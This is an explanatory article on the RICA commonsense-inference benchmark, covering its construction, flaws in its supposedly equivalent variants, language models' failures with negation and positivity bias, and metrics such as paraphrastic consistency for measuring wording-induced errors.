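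The researchers also tested the 480 statements about social life with ordinary people's names in place of the strange ones. Scores hardly changed, so the strange names probably did not make the test hard for those models.

### The data sets and how people checked them

The published version has three sets of statements. The largest contains about 257,000 statements from 43,000 rules. It uses negation and the swaps but no opposites or paraphrases, which gives six forms per rule. Its size comes from the number of rules rather than the variety of wordings.

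Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, checked a second set of 10,000 statements. People wrote the third set, which has 1,600 statements from 80 rules. On the project's website, Zhou and colleagues say that physical, material and social rules each account for 30% of the statements, and rules about time for 10%. These shares fit the number of forms per rule. Sixty rules with 24 forms each make 1,440 statements. The 20 rules about time name only one person, so there is no second person to swap, and they have eight forms each, which makes the other 160 statements.

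For the crowd workers' checks, Zhou and colleagues report agreement as kappa, a measure that corrects for the agreement people would reach by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the raters agreed and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. The reported kappa is 0.72 for the first round of checking and 0.52 for the second. If two raters choose between two equally common answers, chance agreement is 50%, so a kappa of 0.72 means they agreed on 86% of items and 0.52 means 76%.

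About 2,500 of the 10,000 items went to the second round. If these were the doubtful ones, a lower kappa is to be expected there. But if they went on because two workers had disagreed about them, the first-round kappa should have been about 0.5 at most, so 0.72 can't be the plain agreement between two workers on all 10,000 items.

A better sign of quality is how often people fill the blanks with the intended word. In 2020, a group of 20 people did so 85% of the time on a sample of the statements. The website lists a human score of 91.7% for the published version. The remaining answers may be mistakes, since "not less likely to contain" takes some working out, or the official answers may be doubtful.

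The official answers in commonsense tests are often doubtful. Palta, Balepur and colleagues, in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, collected 5,000 ratings of the answer options for 250 questions from two such tests. For more than 20% of the questions, the option rated most plausible wasn't the official answer. RICA's format reduces this problem somewhat, because its two options are opposites and a statement seldom makes both plausible.

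### Whether the variants are equivalent

Zhou and colleagues call the statements in a set logically equivalent, which would mean they are all true in exactly the same situations. The swaps meet this standard. "A is more likely to fit into B" and "B is less likely to fit into A" make the same comparison, just as "A is taller than B" and "B is shorter than A" do. Zhou and colleagues instead justify the swaps by treating MORE(A, B) as the negation of MORE(B, A). That is wrong when A and B are equal, because then neither is more than the other.

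Ties cause trouble for the negated forms. "A is not less likely to fit into B" means that A is at least as likely to fit. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026), which tests how models reason with words like "probably", defines "at least as likely as" to include equal probabilities. "More likely" excludes them. For example, a marble is smaller than a brick, but neither fits into the other, so the statement that the marble is "not less likely" to fit into the brick is true even though "more likely" would be false.

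Putting "not" after the comparison would avoid the problem. "A is less likely to not fit into B" is equivalent to the original, because a higher chance of fitting means a lower chance of not fitting. In the printed set about width, however, "not" comes before the comparison, as in "A does not find it easier to slip through cracks than B".

If A really is more likely to fit than B, "not less likely" is true and "not more likely" is false, so the official answer is the only correct one, even though "not less likely" also covers equal likelihood. But if a model treats A and B as equally likely, perhaps because it hasn't learned the rule, either "more" or "less" makes the negated statement true and the plain statement false. Its answers can then look inconsistent across the set without contradicting each other. People also seldom say that glass is "not less transparent" than stone when they mean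 that it is more transparent, and a model trained on what people write may assign the phrase a low probability for that reason alone.

The vocabulary changes are even less exact. Whether anyone puts A into B depends on their purpose as well as on size. One example on the website replaces "skilled" with "inexperienced", but a talented beginner is both.

The rules about time have a more serious fault. In the website's example, the original statement is that someone eating dinner was probably hungry before eating. In the negated version, the person was probably not hungry, and the word that makes sense is "after". Both statements are reasonable, but they are about different times and neither follows from the other. Someone who was hungry before a very small dinner may still be hungry afterwards. A model could therefore accept one statement and reject the other without being inconsistent.

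### Rules that have exceptions

In classical logic, a general rule written with an arrow allows no exceptions, so the marble and the brick refute the rule about size. The rule about floating has exceptions too, such as the steel nail and the log. Another of RICA's rules, that the larger of two things is harder to carry, fails for a beach ball and a dumbbell.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) describes the mismatch in general terms. In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when we add more, but we may withdraw an everyday conclusion, like the one about Sam's clock, when we learn more. Logicians have developed systems that allow such withdrawals, but RICA's notation is not one of them.

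Rules stated in words often include a qualifier such as "likely" or "probably", which the formulas have no symbol for. Sap and colleagues introduce ATOMIC with the example that if X pays Y a compliment, Y "will likely" return it. Some of the statements on RICA's website also contain "likely" or "probably".

Exceptions to a rule have a limited effect on a test of consistency. When two conclusions are exactly equivalent, an exception makes the official answers wrong for both. This can lower a model's accuracy, but it is no reason for the model's answers to differ between wordings. The invented names also help, because nothing in the statement suggests that a prindag is a beach ball.

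Exceptions would do more harm if the operators reversed the inference. A strict rule would let us conclude that A is not smaller than B if A is not more likely to fit into B. The marble example shows that this doesn't work for a rule that only usually holds. RICA avoids the problem because its statements always go from premise to conclusion.

### The extra difficulty of "not"

Half of the 24 forms contain "not". A model that handles the word poorly may fail these forms even if it has learned the rule.

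Zhou and colleagues tested this in 2020 by adding the necessary fact to 60 statements. A typical item stated that glass is more transparent than stone, that A is glass and B is stone, and that A is therefore "___ transparent than stone". RoBERTa, ALBERT (another masked language model) and GPT-2, all from 2019, were nearly perfect on these. When the researchers put "not" before the blank, the same models did worse than they had without the added fact. They seem to have copied "more" from that fact.

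Negation still causes errors in much newer models. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added a negation to questions that a model had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any other city would be correct. The eight models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%.

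The questions were about facts, logic puzzles and images, not everyday inference, and people don't normally ask questions like "What isn't the capital of Spain?" Some of the repeated answers may come from models treating the "not" as a mistake. But the more confident a model was in its original answer, the more often it repeated that answer after the negation. Yoon and colleagues studied the models' internal workings and conclude that models handle negation by suppressing the original answer and promoting a favoured alternative, and that the suppression can be too weak when the original answer has strong support. If RICA's statements work the same way, a model might be most likely to fail the negated form of a rule when it is confident about the original form.

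The wording of a negation also affects accuracy. Hasan and colleagues gave 29 models short premises and asked yes-or-no questions about what follows from them, with step-by-step reasoning switched off wherever possible. They compared "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid" in otherwise identical questions. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 78% of the time with the single-word negations and 21% with "not". Gemma 4 12B had the largest drop, from 78% to 14%.

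Scores so far below 50% can't come from guessing. The models probably treated "Is it not correct that...?" as an invitation to agree, which is how people often mean it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" to 24% of the questions with single-word negations and to 85% of those with "not". RICA's items are statements, so this misreading can't explain errors on them. Comparing questions without this ambiguity gives a better idea of how much negation itself lowers accuracy. Across all 29 models, accuracy was 71% for questions beginning "Is it true that" and 58% for those beginning "Is it false that".

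A wrong answer to "A is not ___ likely to fit into B" could mean that the model lacks the rule about size or that it mishandles "not". The 12 forms without "not" don't have this ambiguity. Swapping the names or using "contain" still reverses the answer in some of them, so a model can't get them all right by always choosing "more". The largest RICA set has no forms with "contain", and three of its six forms per rule include "not". A model's average score on this set therefore depends more on how it handles negation and the order of names than the variety of the set's 43,000 rules might suggest.

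## What happened when models were tested on statements sharing one rule

Zhou and colleagues tested language models from 2018 and 2019 on RICA's statements, both zero-shot and after fine-tuning. Nearly all scores were about 50%, the same as guessing between two words. The main exception was a test of automatically generated statements, on which the best models scored close to 90% after fine-tuning.

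### Two ways to get an answer from a model

Zhou and colleagues tested most of the models with masked word prediction. They hid the comparative word, such as "more" or "easier", because few other words make sense in that position. They compared the probabilities the model gave to the correct word and its opposite.

Suppose the statement is "A prindag is lighter than a fluberg, so a prindag floats ___ easily than a fluberg", and the model gives "more" a probability of 0.30 and "less" 0.05. The other 0.65 goes to words that aren't scored. The answer counts as correct because "more" has a higher probability than "less".

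For GPT-2, which predicts from left to right, Zhou and colleagues compared the probabilities of two complete sentences. One of RICA's rules is that it is harder for wider things to slip through cracks. The first sentence for this rule is "A is wider than B, so A finds it harder to slip through cracks ...", and the second replaces "harder" with "easier". The words before "harder" or "easier" have the same probability in both sentences, so they don't affect the comparison.

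Imagine that GPT-2 gives "harder" a probability of 0.02 and "easier" 0.05. It then gives "slip" 0.002 after "harder" and 0.001 after "easier", and it gives "cracks" 0.02 and 0.01. If the remaining words are equally likely in both sentences, the comparison is:

$$\frac{P(\text{sentence with "harder"})}{P(\text{sentence with "easier"})}=\frac{0.02}{0.05}\times\frac{0.002}{0.001}\times\frac{0.02}{0.01}=1.6$$

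GPT-2 gets this item right, although it gives "easier" the higher probability at the gap. At that point the model has only the words "A is wider than B, so A finds it", which don't mention cracks, so anything it has learned about width and cracks can affect only the probabilities of the later words. BERT, by contrast, can use the whole sentence when it fills the gap.

### Scores before and after fine-tuning

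Zhou and colleagues used two test sets. One has about 1,000 of the crowd-checked statements, covering 170 rules and chosen from those on which the workers mostly agreed. The other is the set of 1,600 human-written statements, which also includes opposites and paraphrases.

For the main fine-tuning test, the researchers trained each model on 8,000 other crowd-checked statements, repeating each statement with different invented names. The table shows the scores with ten sets of names, or 80,000 training examples. BART, which learned to restore damaged text, and ERNIE, which has added knowledge from a database, are new here.

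| Model | Zero-shot, crowd-checked | Zero-shot, human-written | Fine-tuned, crowd-checked | Fine-tuned, human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (2018) | 49.2% | 49.4% | 85.9% | 50.6% |
| RoBERTa-large (2019) | 51.8% | 49.7% | 84.7% | 51.1% |
| ERNIE (2019) | 48.0% | 50.3% | 87.4% | 49.8% |
| BART (2019) | 47.5% | 50.4% | 79.7% | 50.5% |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 51.3% | 49.6% | 71.6% | 49.9% |

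ERNIE's extra knowledge made no difference in the zero-shot tests. In fine-tuning, it learned from far fewer examples than the other models and reached 87% on the crowd-checked statements with 5% of the training data, but its score on the human-written statements still didn't change.

Some models scored much higher when trained with more sets of names. BERT-large scored 61% on the crowd-checked statements after training with one set and 86% after training with ten. Adding names also meant more training steps on the same 8,000 statements, so the gain may have come from the repetition rather than the names.

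Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on 100,000 unchecked generated statements. RoBERTa-large then scored 53.9% on the human-written set, the highest of more than 50 fine-tuned results. This might be a small real gain, since guessing on 1,600 independent items would usually give between 47.5% and 52.5%. But statements from the same rule aren't independent, and the highest of so many scores will tend to look good by chance.

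After the same training, GPT-2 scored only 33% on the crowd-checked statements. A score that far below 50% means it systematically chose the wrong word. Wrong answers in the training data are unlikely to be the cause, because crowd workers reversed only about 300 of the 10,000 official answers they checked.

The human score of 91.7% comes from 20 people who had not helped write the statements. They answered about 130 statements, a 5% sample of the two test sets, and the researchers took the majority answer to each one. A majority vote removes many individual mistakes. For example, if three people vote independently and each is right 82% of the time, the majority is right 91% of the time. Comparing the majority's score with a single model's therefore somewhat favors people, but the gap is far too large for voting to explain.

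Zhou and colleagues give RoBERTa-large a zero-shot score of 58.8% on the two test sets combined, but an average of its separate scores, 51.8% and 49.7%, can't be that high. The leaderboard at INK Lab, the University of Southern California group behind RICA, lists 50.3% for the same model, which fits the separate scores.

### The preference for positive words

The zero-shot models were much more accurate when the correct word was a positive one, such as "more" or "easier", than when it was a negative one, such as "less" or "harder", so they were not guessing at random. Zhou and colleagues call this a positivity bias and think it may arise because the positive words appear more often in text.

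A bias of this kind always leads to 50% on a balanced test. Suppose a model picks the positive word in a share $q$ of statements, whatever they are about. It gets a share $q$ of the positive half right and $1-q$ of the negative half:

$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,q+\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-q)=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

The share of "more" answers in the 2020 tests was $q=0.94$. With this value, the model is right on 94% of the statements that need a positive word and 6% of the others. A model that guesses at random is right on 50% of each kind.

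The same arithmetic hides any effect of wording. Zhou and colleagues balanced positive and negative answers within each linguistic operator as well as overall, so a model that always answers "more" scores 50% on the negated statements, the opposites and the paraphrases without responding to any of them. The researchers therefore compared the operators only after fine-tuning, which had weakened the bias in RoBERTa and GPT-2.

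A strong bias can also hide some knowledge of the rule. Suppose the model that gave "more" 0.30 and "less" 0.05 when the prindag was lighter gives them 0.28 and 0.07 when the prindag is heavier. "More" is now four times as likely as "less" instead of six, so the probabilities moved in the right direction. But "more" is still more likely, so the model gets one of the two statements wrong. Comparing the two ratios would detect the shift, while accuracy depends only on which word is more likely. The zero-shot scores show that these models did not use the rules to choose their answers, but they are weaker evidence that the models had learned nothing about the rules.

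### What the models may have learned from fine-tuning

RoBERTa-large's score on the crowd-checked statements levelled off at around 80% after 10,000 training examples, while its score on the human-written ones stayed near 50% up to 80,000. Zhou and colleagues suspect the improvement came from matching patterns in the generated sentences rather than learning common sense. Fine-tuning helped models more when they were tested on reworded Winograd sentences.

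Zhou and colleagues' examples suggest one such pattern. Their paper lists ten automatic methods for collecting rules, with a sample rule for each, and in all ten samples A has more of something or does it better. For example, if A is a priest, A prays more, and if A assesses a patient and B does not, A is more analytical. The samples lean this way because the databases record what a priest does but seldom what a priest does less than other people.

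A model could then answer without knowing anything about priests or patients. It would start from "more", switch to "less" if the sentence contains "not", and switch again if the names come in a different order in the two halves. The generated statements use only negation and swaps, so these steps would give the right answer to every form of a rule that begins with "more".

This method would not work on the human-written rules. Of the 60 that don't concern time, 30 have a positive word in their original form and 30 have a negative one, such as the rule that something made of metal should float "worse" than something made of rubber. A model that started from "more" and handled all the other changes correctly would get every form of the negative rules wrong, and would score 50% across the 60 rules.

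This one habit would explain both the high and the low scores, but the published scores don't prove that the models had it. The human-written statements are also harder in other ways. They contain opposites and paraphrases that never appeared in the fine-tuning data, and people worded them more freely.

After fine-tuning, accuracy varied significantly between operators. A bias toward "more" would give about 50% for all of them, which suggests that it wasn't the only factor. The models did worst when the statement used an opposite, such as "contain" in place of "fit into". Statements with both "not" and an opposite were not necessarily harder, although they involve two changes.

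Zhou and colleagues speculate that the model was using some pattern in the double change. Possibly the two changes cancel out. If A is smaller than B, then A is "more" likely to fit into B, "less" likely to contain B, and "not more" likely to contain B. A model that overlooked both "not" and the change of verb would answer "more" to all three. It would get the double change right and the single change wrong, without having worked out either.

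The invented names are an unlikely cause of the low scores, because ordinary people's names made little difference in the statements about social life.

### Passing every statement of a rule

Zhou and colleagues count a model as successful only if it performs as well as people on all the statements of a rule. This is a much stricter standard than average accuracy. A model that guesses has a one in two chance of getting a single statement right, but about a one in 17 million chance of getting all 24 right.

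Yet their main results are averages over all statements. An average can't tell us how many rules a model passed. The generated rules have about six forms each. Take a model that scores 87% on them, so that it gets 13% of the statements wrong:

- If the errors all fall on the same rules, the model fails every form of 13% of the rules and passes the other 87%.
- If the errors are independent of each other, it passes $0.87^6$, or 43%.
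- If no rule has more than one error, 78% of the rules have an error and only 22% pass.

A model that applied most of the rules correctly but lacked a few would have the same score in the table as one that failed on some wording of almost every rule. The difference matters a great deal in judging whether they reason.

An appendix chart of RoBERTa-large's masked word predictions comes closer to the stricter standard. Average accuracy is close to guessing across all the statement sets, which means the model can't have passed any of the rules. But always answering "more" would produce the same flat chart, so the chart adds little to what the positivity bias already explains.

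Scores by rule would be more informative for the fine-tuned models, but the published tables give only averages for them. If those models started from "more" and counted reversals, their scores on the human-written statements should be high for rules whose original answer is "more" and very low for the others. If they failed to recognise the new wordings, their scores should be closer to 50% for most rules.

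### Whether trouble with "not" explains the scores

A model that applied every rule perfectly but ignored "not" would fail the half of the forms that contain it and again score 50%.

Language models of BERT's generation often ignored negation. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) added a negation to fill-in-the-blank sentences about facts. BERT-large completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", and it gave "fly" a higher probability in the second. On sentences about common sense, its first choice was the same with and without the negation in 31% of cases. Its overall ranking of the possible words hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.89.

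The researchers suspected that negated sentences are too rare in text for a model to learn from them, so they trained a new BERT on artificial text with equal numbers of positive and negated sentences. The text described 200 invented subjects using ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad". If a subject was good, the sentences "x is good" and "x is not bad" were both true. For 30% of the subjects, the training text had only positive or only negated sentences, and BERT had to complete the other kind in the test.

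BERT filled the gap correctly in about 90% of the sentences it had trained on but only 20% of the new ones. Training on equal numbers of sentences with and without "not" was not enough to teach it how negation works. When the researchers fine-tuned it to label sentences as true or false, it labelled all the new sentences correctly. Choosing between two labels is easier than finding the right word, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Still, the second result shows that BERT could learn to use "not" when the training task depended on it.

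In RICA's tests before fine-tuning, the models nearly always answered "more". Weak handling of "not" may well have added to their difficulties, but ignoring the word would not produce this pattern, because a model that did so would have answered "less" about as often as "more". After fine-tuning, the best models scored over 85% on crowd-checked statements, about half of which contain "not". They could not have done that while ignoring the word, so their failure on the human-written statements must have had at least one other cause.

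Kassner and Schütze also found that a single misleading word could change BERT's answer. When they put "Talk?" in front of "Birds can ___", BERT filled the gap with "talk". With the most misleading words, BERT-large lost over 60% of its previously correct answers in most of the groups of facts they tested. In RICA's tests, models similarly copied "more" from an added fact even though "not" made that answer wrong.

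Zhou and colleagues also estimated which words most influenced BERT's predictions for RICA. The top three were "than", "not" and "so". BERT's predictions therefore depended on "not" to some extent, but this did not lead to correct answers. The estimates are rough because the list of important words changed from run to run, and the researchers kept only words that appeared in at least three of five runs.

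#### Asking a question or completing a sentence

Larger models can answer a question correctly and then write a sentence that contradicts the answer. Chen, Shi and colleagues tested this in *Say What You Mean!* (2023) with 4,000 everyday claims, half true and half false. In one task, the model answered a question such as "do lions live in the ocean?" In the other, it received the keywords "lion, located at, ocean" and had to write a true sentence, which in this case required a negation.

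| Model, with ten worked examples | False facts rejected when asked | False facts negated when writing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 66.9% | 79.8% |
| text-davinci-002 (2022) | 84.7% | 61.4% |
| text-davinci-003 (2022) | 79.5% | 73.6% |
| ChatGPT (2022) | 85.7% | 78.4% |

GPT-3 looks like an exception, but it also wrote negations where they didn't belong and got only 31% of the true facts right in the writing task. Among the other models, later ones had a smaller gap. Chen and colleagues think training on human feedback may have helped, because people often correct a model or tell it not to do something.

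Word association was part of the problem. Three of the best models made more mistakes on false facts when the two things in the statement often appeared together in text. For example, birds and worms are often mentioned together, and models tended to write that worms can eat birds. Having text-davinci-002 write out a deduction first raised its score on false facts from 61% to 71% but lowered its score on true ones from 89% to 84%.

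RICA's two methods are closer to the writing task than to the questions. They measure which word a model is likely to produce in a sentence, and a model may do badly at that even if it could correctly answer a direct question about prindags and fluberg. Direct questions would not have worked well on the 2019 models, which had no training in following instructions. For later models, the choice of method could affect the result considerably.

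#### Negation in larger and newer models

Researchers disagree about whether larger models handle negation better. Hasan and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison in which larger models in the GPT-3 generation were no better at noticing a negation than smaller ones, and sometimes worse, unless they had instruction training. They also cite results from a benchmark of about 400,000 true and false commonsense sentences, two thirds of them with a negation, which García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues introduced in *This is not a Dataset*. Fine-tuning on such sentences helped models but did not solve the problem. In *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem*, Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues tested models on paired sentences in four languages and found that larger models can do better.

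Some of these errors may have nothing to do with negation, since a model that doesn't know a country's capital will also do badly on a negated question about it. Kim, Koo and Lim, in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, criticise earlier studies for testing knowledge and negation separately, which makes it hard to tell a failure of logic from a lack of knowledge. RICA's sets contain both the plain and the negated form of each rule, so its data would allow a comparison of the two if the scores were broken down by rule.

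A model can also process the negation correctly and still answer wrongly. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked inside two small open models, Mistral 7B (2023) and Llama 3.1 8B (2024). Some components represented phrases such as "not gas" correctly, by making liquids and solids more likely, but attention in the late layers favoured simple shortcuts and often overrode those components. When the researchers switched off that late attention, the models answered far more of the negated questions correctly. RICA's zero-shot models might have had a similar conflict between the rule and the preference for "more", but accuracy scores can't show whether they did.

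### Small models and an unfamiliar task

The models that RICA's designers list have between 117 million and 406 million parameters. GPT-3, released in 2020, has more than 400 times as many as the largest of them, so the results can't show what pretrained transformers in general can do.

The task was also unfamiliar, since few texts compare two things with meaningless names and people rarely write "not less likely to contain". Fine-tuning on thousands of examples in the same format should have removed much of this difficulty, and it did for the generated statements. The human-written statements kept the format but introduced new rules and new wordings at once, and the published scores don't separate the effects of the two. Training a model on some wordings of a rule and testing it on the others would separate them.

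The designers also changed the task, giving the statements to versions of RoBERTa and BART fine-tuned for natural language inference. These models labelled most of the premise and conclusion pairs "neutral". The designers count this as a failure to grasp the inference, but "neutral" means that the premise leaves the conclusion open, which is a defensible answer when the rule has exceptions.

Later models appear to have no published RICA scores. The INK Lab leaderboard still lists only the original five models, so nobody knows whether a model from 2025 or 2026 would pass all 24 forms of a rule. The existing statements would no longer be a reliable test, because they have been public since 2021 and newer models may have trained on them. Changing the invented names would not be enough, since the rest of each sentence would stay the same. A new test would need new rules, which the generation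 method can produce.

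## How consistency is measured, and how much error comes from wording

The published averages for RICA don't show whether a model fails every wording of a few rules or some wordings of many. To tell these apart, researchers group the versions of each problem and compare a model's answers within each group. They use stability and paraphrastic consistency for rewordings that keep the correct answer, and pair accuracy for small edits that reverse it.

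### Stability and pair accuracy

One sentence in the Winograd Schema Challenge is "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy." "He" refers to the son, but would refer to the man if "heavy" were changed to "weak". Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations*, reworded such sentences without changing which person the pronoun refers to. For example, they made both people plural in "The men couldn't lift their sons because they were so heavy."

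Stability is the share of reworded sentences on which a model picks the same referent as on the original:

$$S=\frac{\text{rewordings with the same choice as on the original}}{\text{all rewordings}}$$

The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so a model that wrongly picks "the man" in the original and "the men" in the rewording counts as stable.

Pair accuracy is the share of twins, such as the "heavy" and "weak" sentences, on which a model gets both right:

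$$A_{\text{pair}}=\frac{\text{pairs with both answers correct}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Guessing between two options gives a pair accuracy of 25%. A model that gets 80% of single sentences right has a pair accuracy of 64% if its errors are independent, but the figure can range from 60%, when no pair has two errors, to 80%, when every pair with an error has two.

We can also calculate from the two scores how often a model gives both twins the same answer. When it does, it gets exactly one of them right. Let $b$ be the share of pairs with both answers right and $s$ the share with exactly one right. Average accuracy is then $a=b+s/2$, so $s=2(a-b)$. A model that always picks the first person mentioned has an average accuracy of 50% and a pair accuracy of 0%, so $s$ is 100%. Its stability is also 100% if the rewordings keep the two people in the same order.

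### Paraphrastic consistency

Stability compares each rewording with the original sentence, although the original is only one of many ways to word the problem. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, instead compare any two wordings of the same problem. Their measure, paraphrastic consistency or $P_C$, is the probability that a model gets both right or both wrong.

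Suppose a model gets a share $\theta$ of the wordings of one problem right. If we draw two wordings at random, the model is right on both with probability $\theta^2$ and wrong on both with probability $(1-\theta)^2$. Writing $E$ for the average over all problems gives

$$P_C=E[\theta^2]+E[(1-\theta)^2]$$

The second square is $1-2\theta+\theta^2$, so the two squares add up to $1-2\theta+2\theta^2$, which is the same as $1-2\theta(1-\theta)$. Therefore

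$$P_C=1-2\,E[\theta(1-\theta)]$$

The product $\theta(1-\theta)$ is the probability that the model is right on the first wording and wrong on the second. The factor of 2 accounts for the opposite order.

When a question has only two possible answers, giving the same answer twice means being right twice or wrong twice, so stability and $P_C$ count the same kind of agreement. With more options, a model can give two different wrong answers, which $P_C$ counts as consistent but stability does not.

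The table shows three imaginary models that each answer 80% of all wordings correctly.

| Model | Accuracy on the wordings of each problem | $P_C$ | Problems right in every wording | Variance due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% on four problems in five, 0% on the fifth | 1.00 | 80% | 0% |
| B | 80% on every problem | 0.68 | 0% | 100% |
| C | 100% on seven problems in ten, 50% on two, 0% on one | 0.90 | 70% | 31% |

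For model A, $\theta$ is always 1 or 0, so $\theta(1-\theta)$ is always 0 and $P_C$ is 1. For model B, $\theta(1-\theta)$ is $0.8\times0.2=0.16$ on every problem, so $P_C$ is $1-0.32=0.68$. Model A may lack the knowledge needed for one problem in five. Model B has shown that it can solve every problem, but it fails each one in some wordings. Both models would score about 80% on an ordinary test with one wording per problem.

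### The share of variance due to wording

The lowest possible $P_C$ depends on a model's overall accuracy $A$. It occurs when $\theta$ equals $A$ on every problem, as for model B, and equals $1-2A(1-A)$. This is 0.68 for a model that is right 80% of the time and 0.905 for one that is right 95% of the time. A $P_C$ of 0.905 is therefore fairly good for the first model and the worst possible for the second.

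To allow for this, Srikanth and colleagues calculate how much of the variation in a model's correctness comes from wording. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the variance of the scores across all wordings of all problems is $A(1-A)$. A standard result in probability, the law of total variance, splits it into two parts:

$$A(1-A)=E[\theta(1-\theta)]+\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first part is the average variance among wordings of the same problem. The second is the variance between problems, some of which are harder than others. Since $E[\theta(1-\theta)]$ equals $(1-P_C)/2$, the share due to wording is

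$$\frac{E[\theta(1-\theta)]}{A(1-A)}=\frac{1-P_C}{2A(1-A)}$$

In this calculation, every difference within a problem counts as an effect of wording. That is reasonable only if the model always gives the same answer to the same text, and many language models choose their words partly at random. A model with an 80% chance of being right each time it answers, whatever the problem or the wording, would have a $P_C$ of 0.68, the same as model B's, even though wording has no effect on it.

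Testers can separate the effect of wording from variation between runs by giving the model each wording several times. *Brittlebench* (2026) splits the variance into parts for item difficulty, wording and variation between runs. If testers run each wording only once, the part for wording also includes variation between runs, so it is an upper limit on the effect of wording. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) similarly separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question.

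Setting a model to choose the most likely token at every step removes most of the randomness but not all of it. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), repeated runs of the same wording under this setting still differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases.

### ParaNLU: 1,000 problems in several wordings each

Srikanth and colleagues built the ParaNLU dataset to measure $P_C$ on two commonsense tasks. One is abductive inference, which means finding the most likely explanation. The model sees the beginning and end of a story and picks the more plausible of two accounts of what happened in between. One story begins with George deciding to buy a TV and ends with it turning out just as he had hoped. The two options are that the TV had a cracked screen, or that George took it home, unpacked it and put it where he wanted it.

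In the defeasible task, the model decides whether a new fact makes a conclusion more or less likely. In one example, the premise is that a woman throws a ball down a bowling alley, and the conclusion is that she is getting a strike. The new fact, that the ball falls in the gutter first, makes the conclusion less likely.

The researchers took 250 abductive problems and 750 defeasible ones. The defeasible problems came in equal numbers from extensions of SNLI, ATOMIC and a collection of social norms. For each problem, three online workers wrote three rewordings each, changing only the new fact or the two possible explanations. To encourage variety, a display showed the workers how much their wording overlapped with the original as they typed. After checking the rewordings, the researchers kept 7,782, an average of about 7.8 per problem.

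#### What counts as the same problem

Srikanth and colleagues asked for label-preserving paraphrases, which keep the correct answer the same, don't contradict the rest of the problem, and fit the situation that the original sentence describes. A paraphrase did not have to mean exactly the same as the original.

In one problem, a man stands in front of a cashier, the conclusion is that he is smiling, and the new fact is that he got a discount. The researchers accept "The man saved 10% with a coupon" as a rewording, even though it adds a percentage and a coupon. They are stricter about changes to the situation itself. In a problem where two men with skateboards adjust their wheels as they walk, they accept "changing the settings on their wheels" but reject "re-wax their boards."

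A small change in wording can easily alter the answer. In one problem, the conclusion is that it's okay to cancel a job interview, and the new fact that you are too lazy to get out of bed weakens it. A worker's rejected rewording said that you feel sick and can't get up, which is a good reason to cancel.

One of the researchers checked every rewording. A second researcher and two outsiders then judged whether the rewordings in a sample of 100 were valid, and the agreement among all four people had a kappa of 0.81. The team had also tried to check the rewordings with language models trained to recognise entailment, but found the models too strict because they required equivalent meanings.

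The looser definition makes the rewordings more like the ones different writers would produce. It also makes $P_C$ a less direct measure of how well a model understands language. Srikanth and colleagues want to separate failures to understand a sentence from failures of knowledge or reasoning. But a model could know that discounts please people without knowing that coupons provide discounts. If it failed only the coupon version, the failure would count in $P_C$ as an effect of wording, although the model lacked a fact.

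#### Results by model

The researchers chose problems on which the confidence of RoBERTa (2019) in the right answer ranged from very low to very high, so hard problems were much more common than in the original tests. RoBERTa got 87% of the full SNLI-based test right but only 51% of the problems chosen from it. The researchers corrected for this by weighting the results to match the spread of confidence in the full tests. The table gives the corrected scores for the rewordings.

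| Model | Abductive: accuracy / $P_C$ | SNLI: accuracy / $P_C$ | ATOMIC: accuracy / $P_C$ | Social norms: accuracy / $P_C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 52.4% / 100% | 52.6% / 80.9% | 53.2% / 76.5% | 54.9% / 78.5% |
| BiLSTM | 51.6% / 100% | 60.4% / 74.2% | 61.1% / 74.8% | 59.7% / 72.8% |
| RoBERTa (2019) | 81.5% / 86.3% | 84.6% / 90.1% | 77.9% / 87.1% | 87.8% / 91.9% |
| DeBERTa-v3 (2021) | 77.3% / 79.7% | 80.5% / 84.1% | 81.8% / 87.3% | 78.6% / 83.7% |
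| GPT-3 Curie | 51.4% / 79.1% | 51.3% / 88.0% | 50.6% / 89.6% | 53.0% / 90.9% |

The bag-of-words model classifies a text by the words and short phrases in it. The BiLSTM is an older type of neural network without a transformer's pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3, a later masked language model, on thousands of examples. They put 36 worked examples in the input to Curie, one of the weaker versions of GPT-3.

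On the SNLI part, RoBERTa had an accuracy of 84.6% and a $P_C$ of 90.1%. The share of variance due to wording is therefore

$$\frac{1-0.901}{2\times0.846\times0.154}=\frac{0.099}{0.261}\approx0.38$$

About 38% of the variance in RoBERTa's correctness comes from wording and the other 62% from differences between problems. This does not mean that wording caused 38% of its errors. If RoBERTa gets one wording wrong, the probability that it gets another wording of the same problem right is $0.0495/0.154$, or 32%. If its errors had nothing to do with the problem, that probability would equal its overall accuracy, 84.6%. The share of variance that comes from wording, 38%, is the ratio of the first probability to the second.

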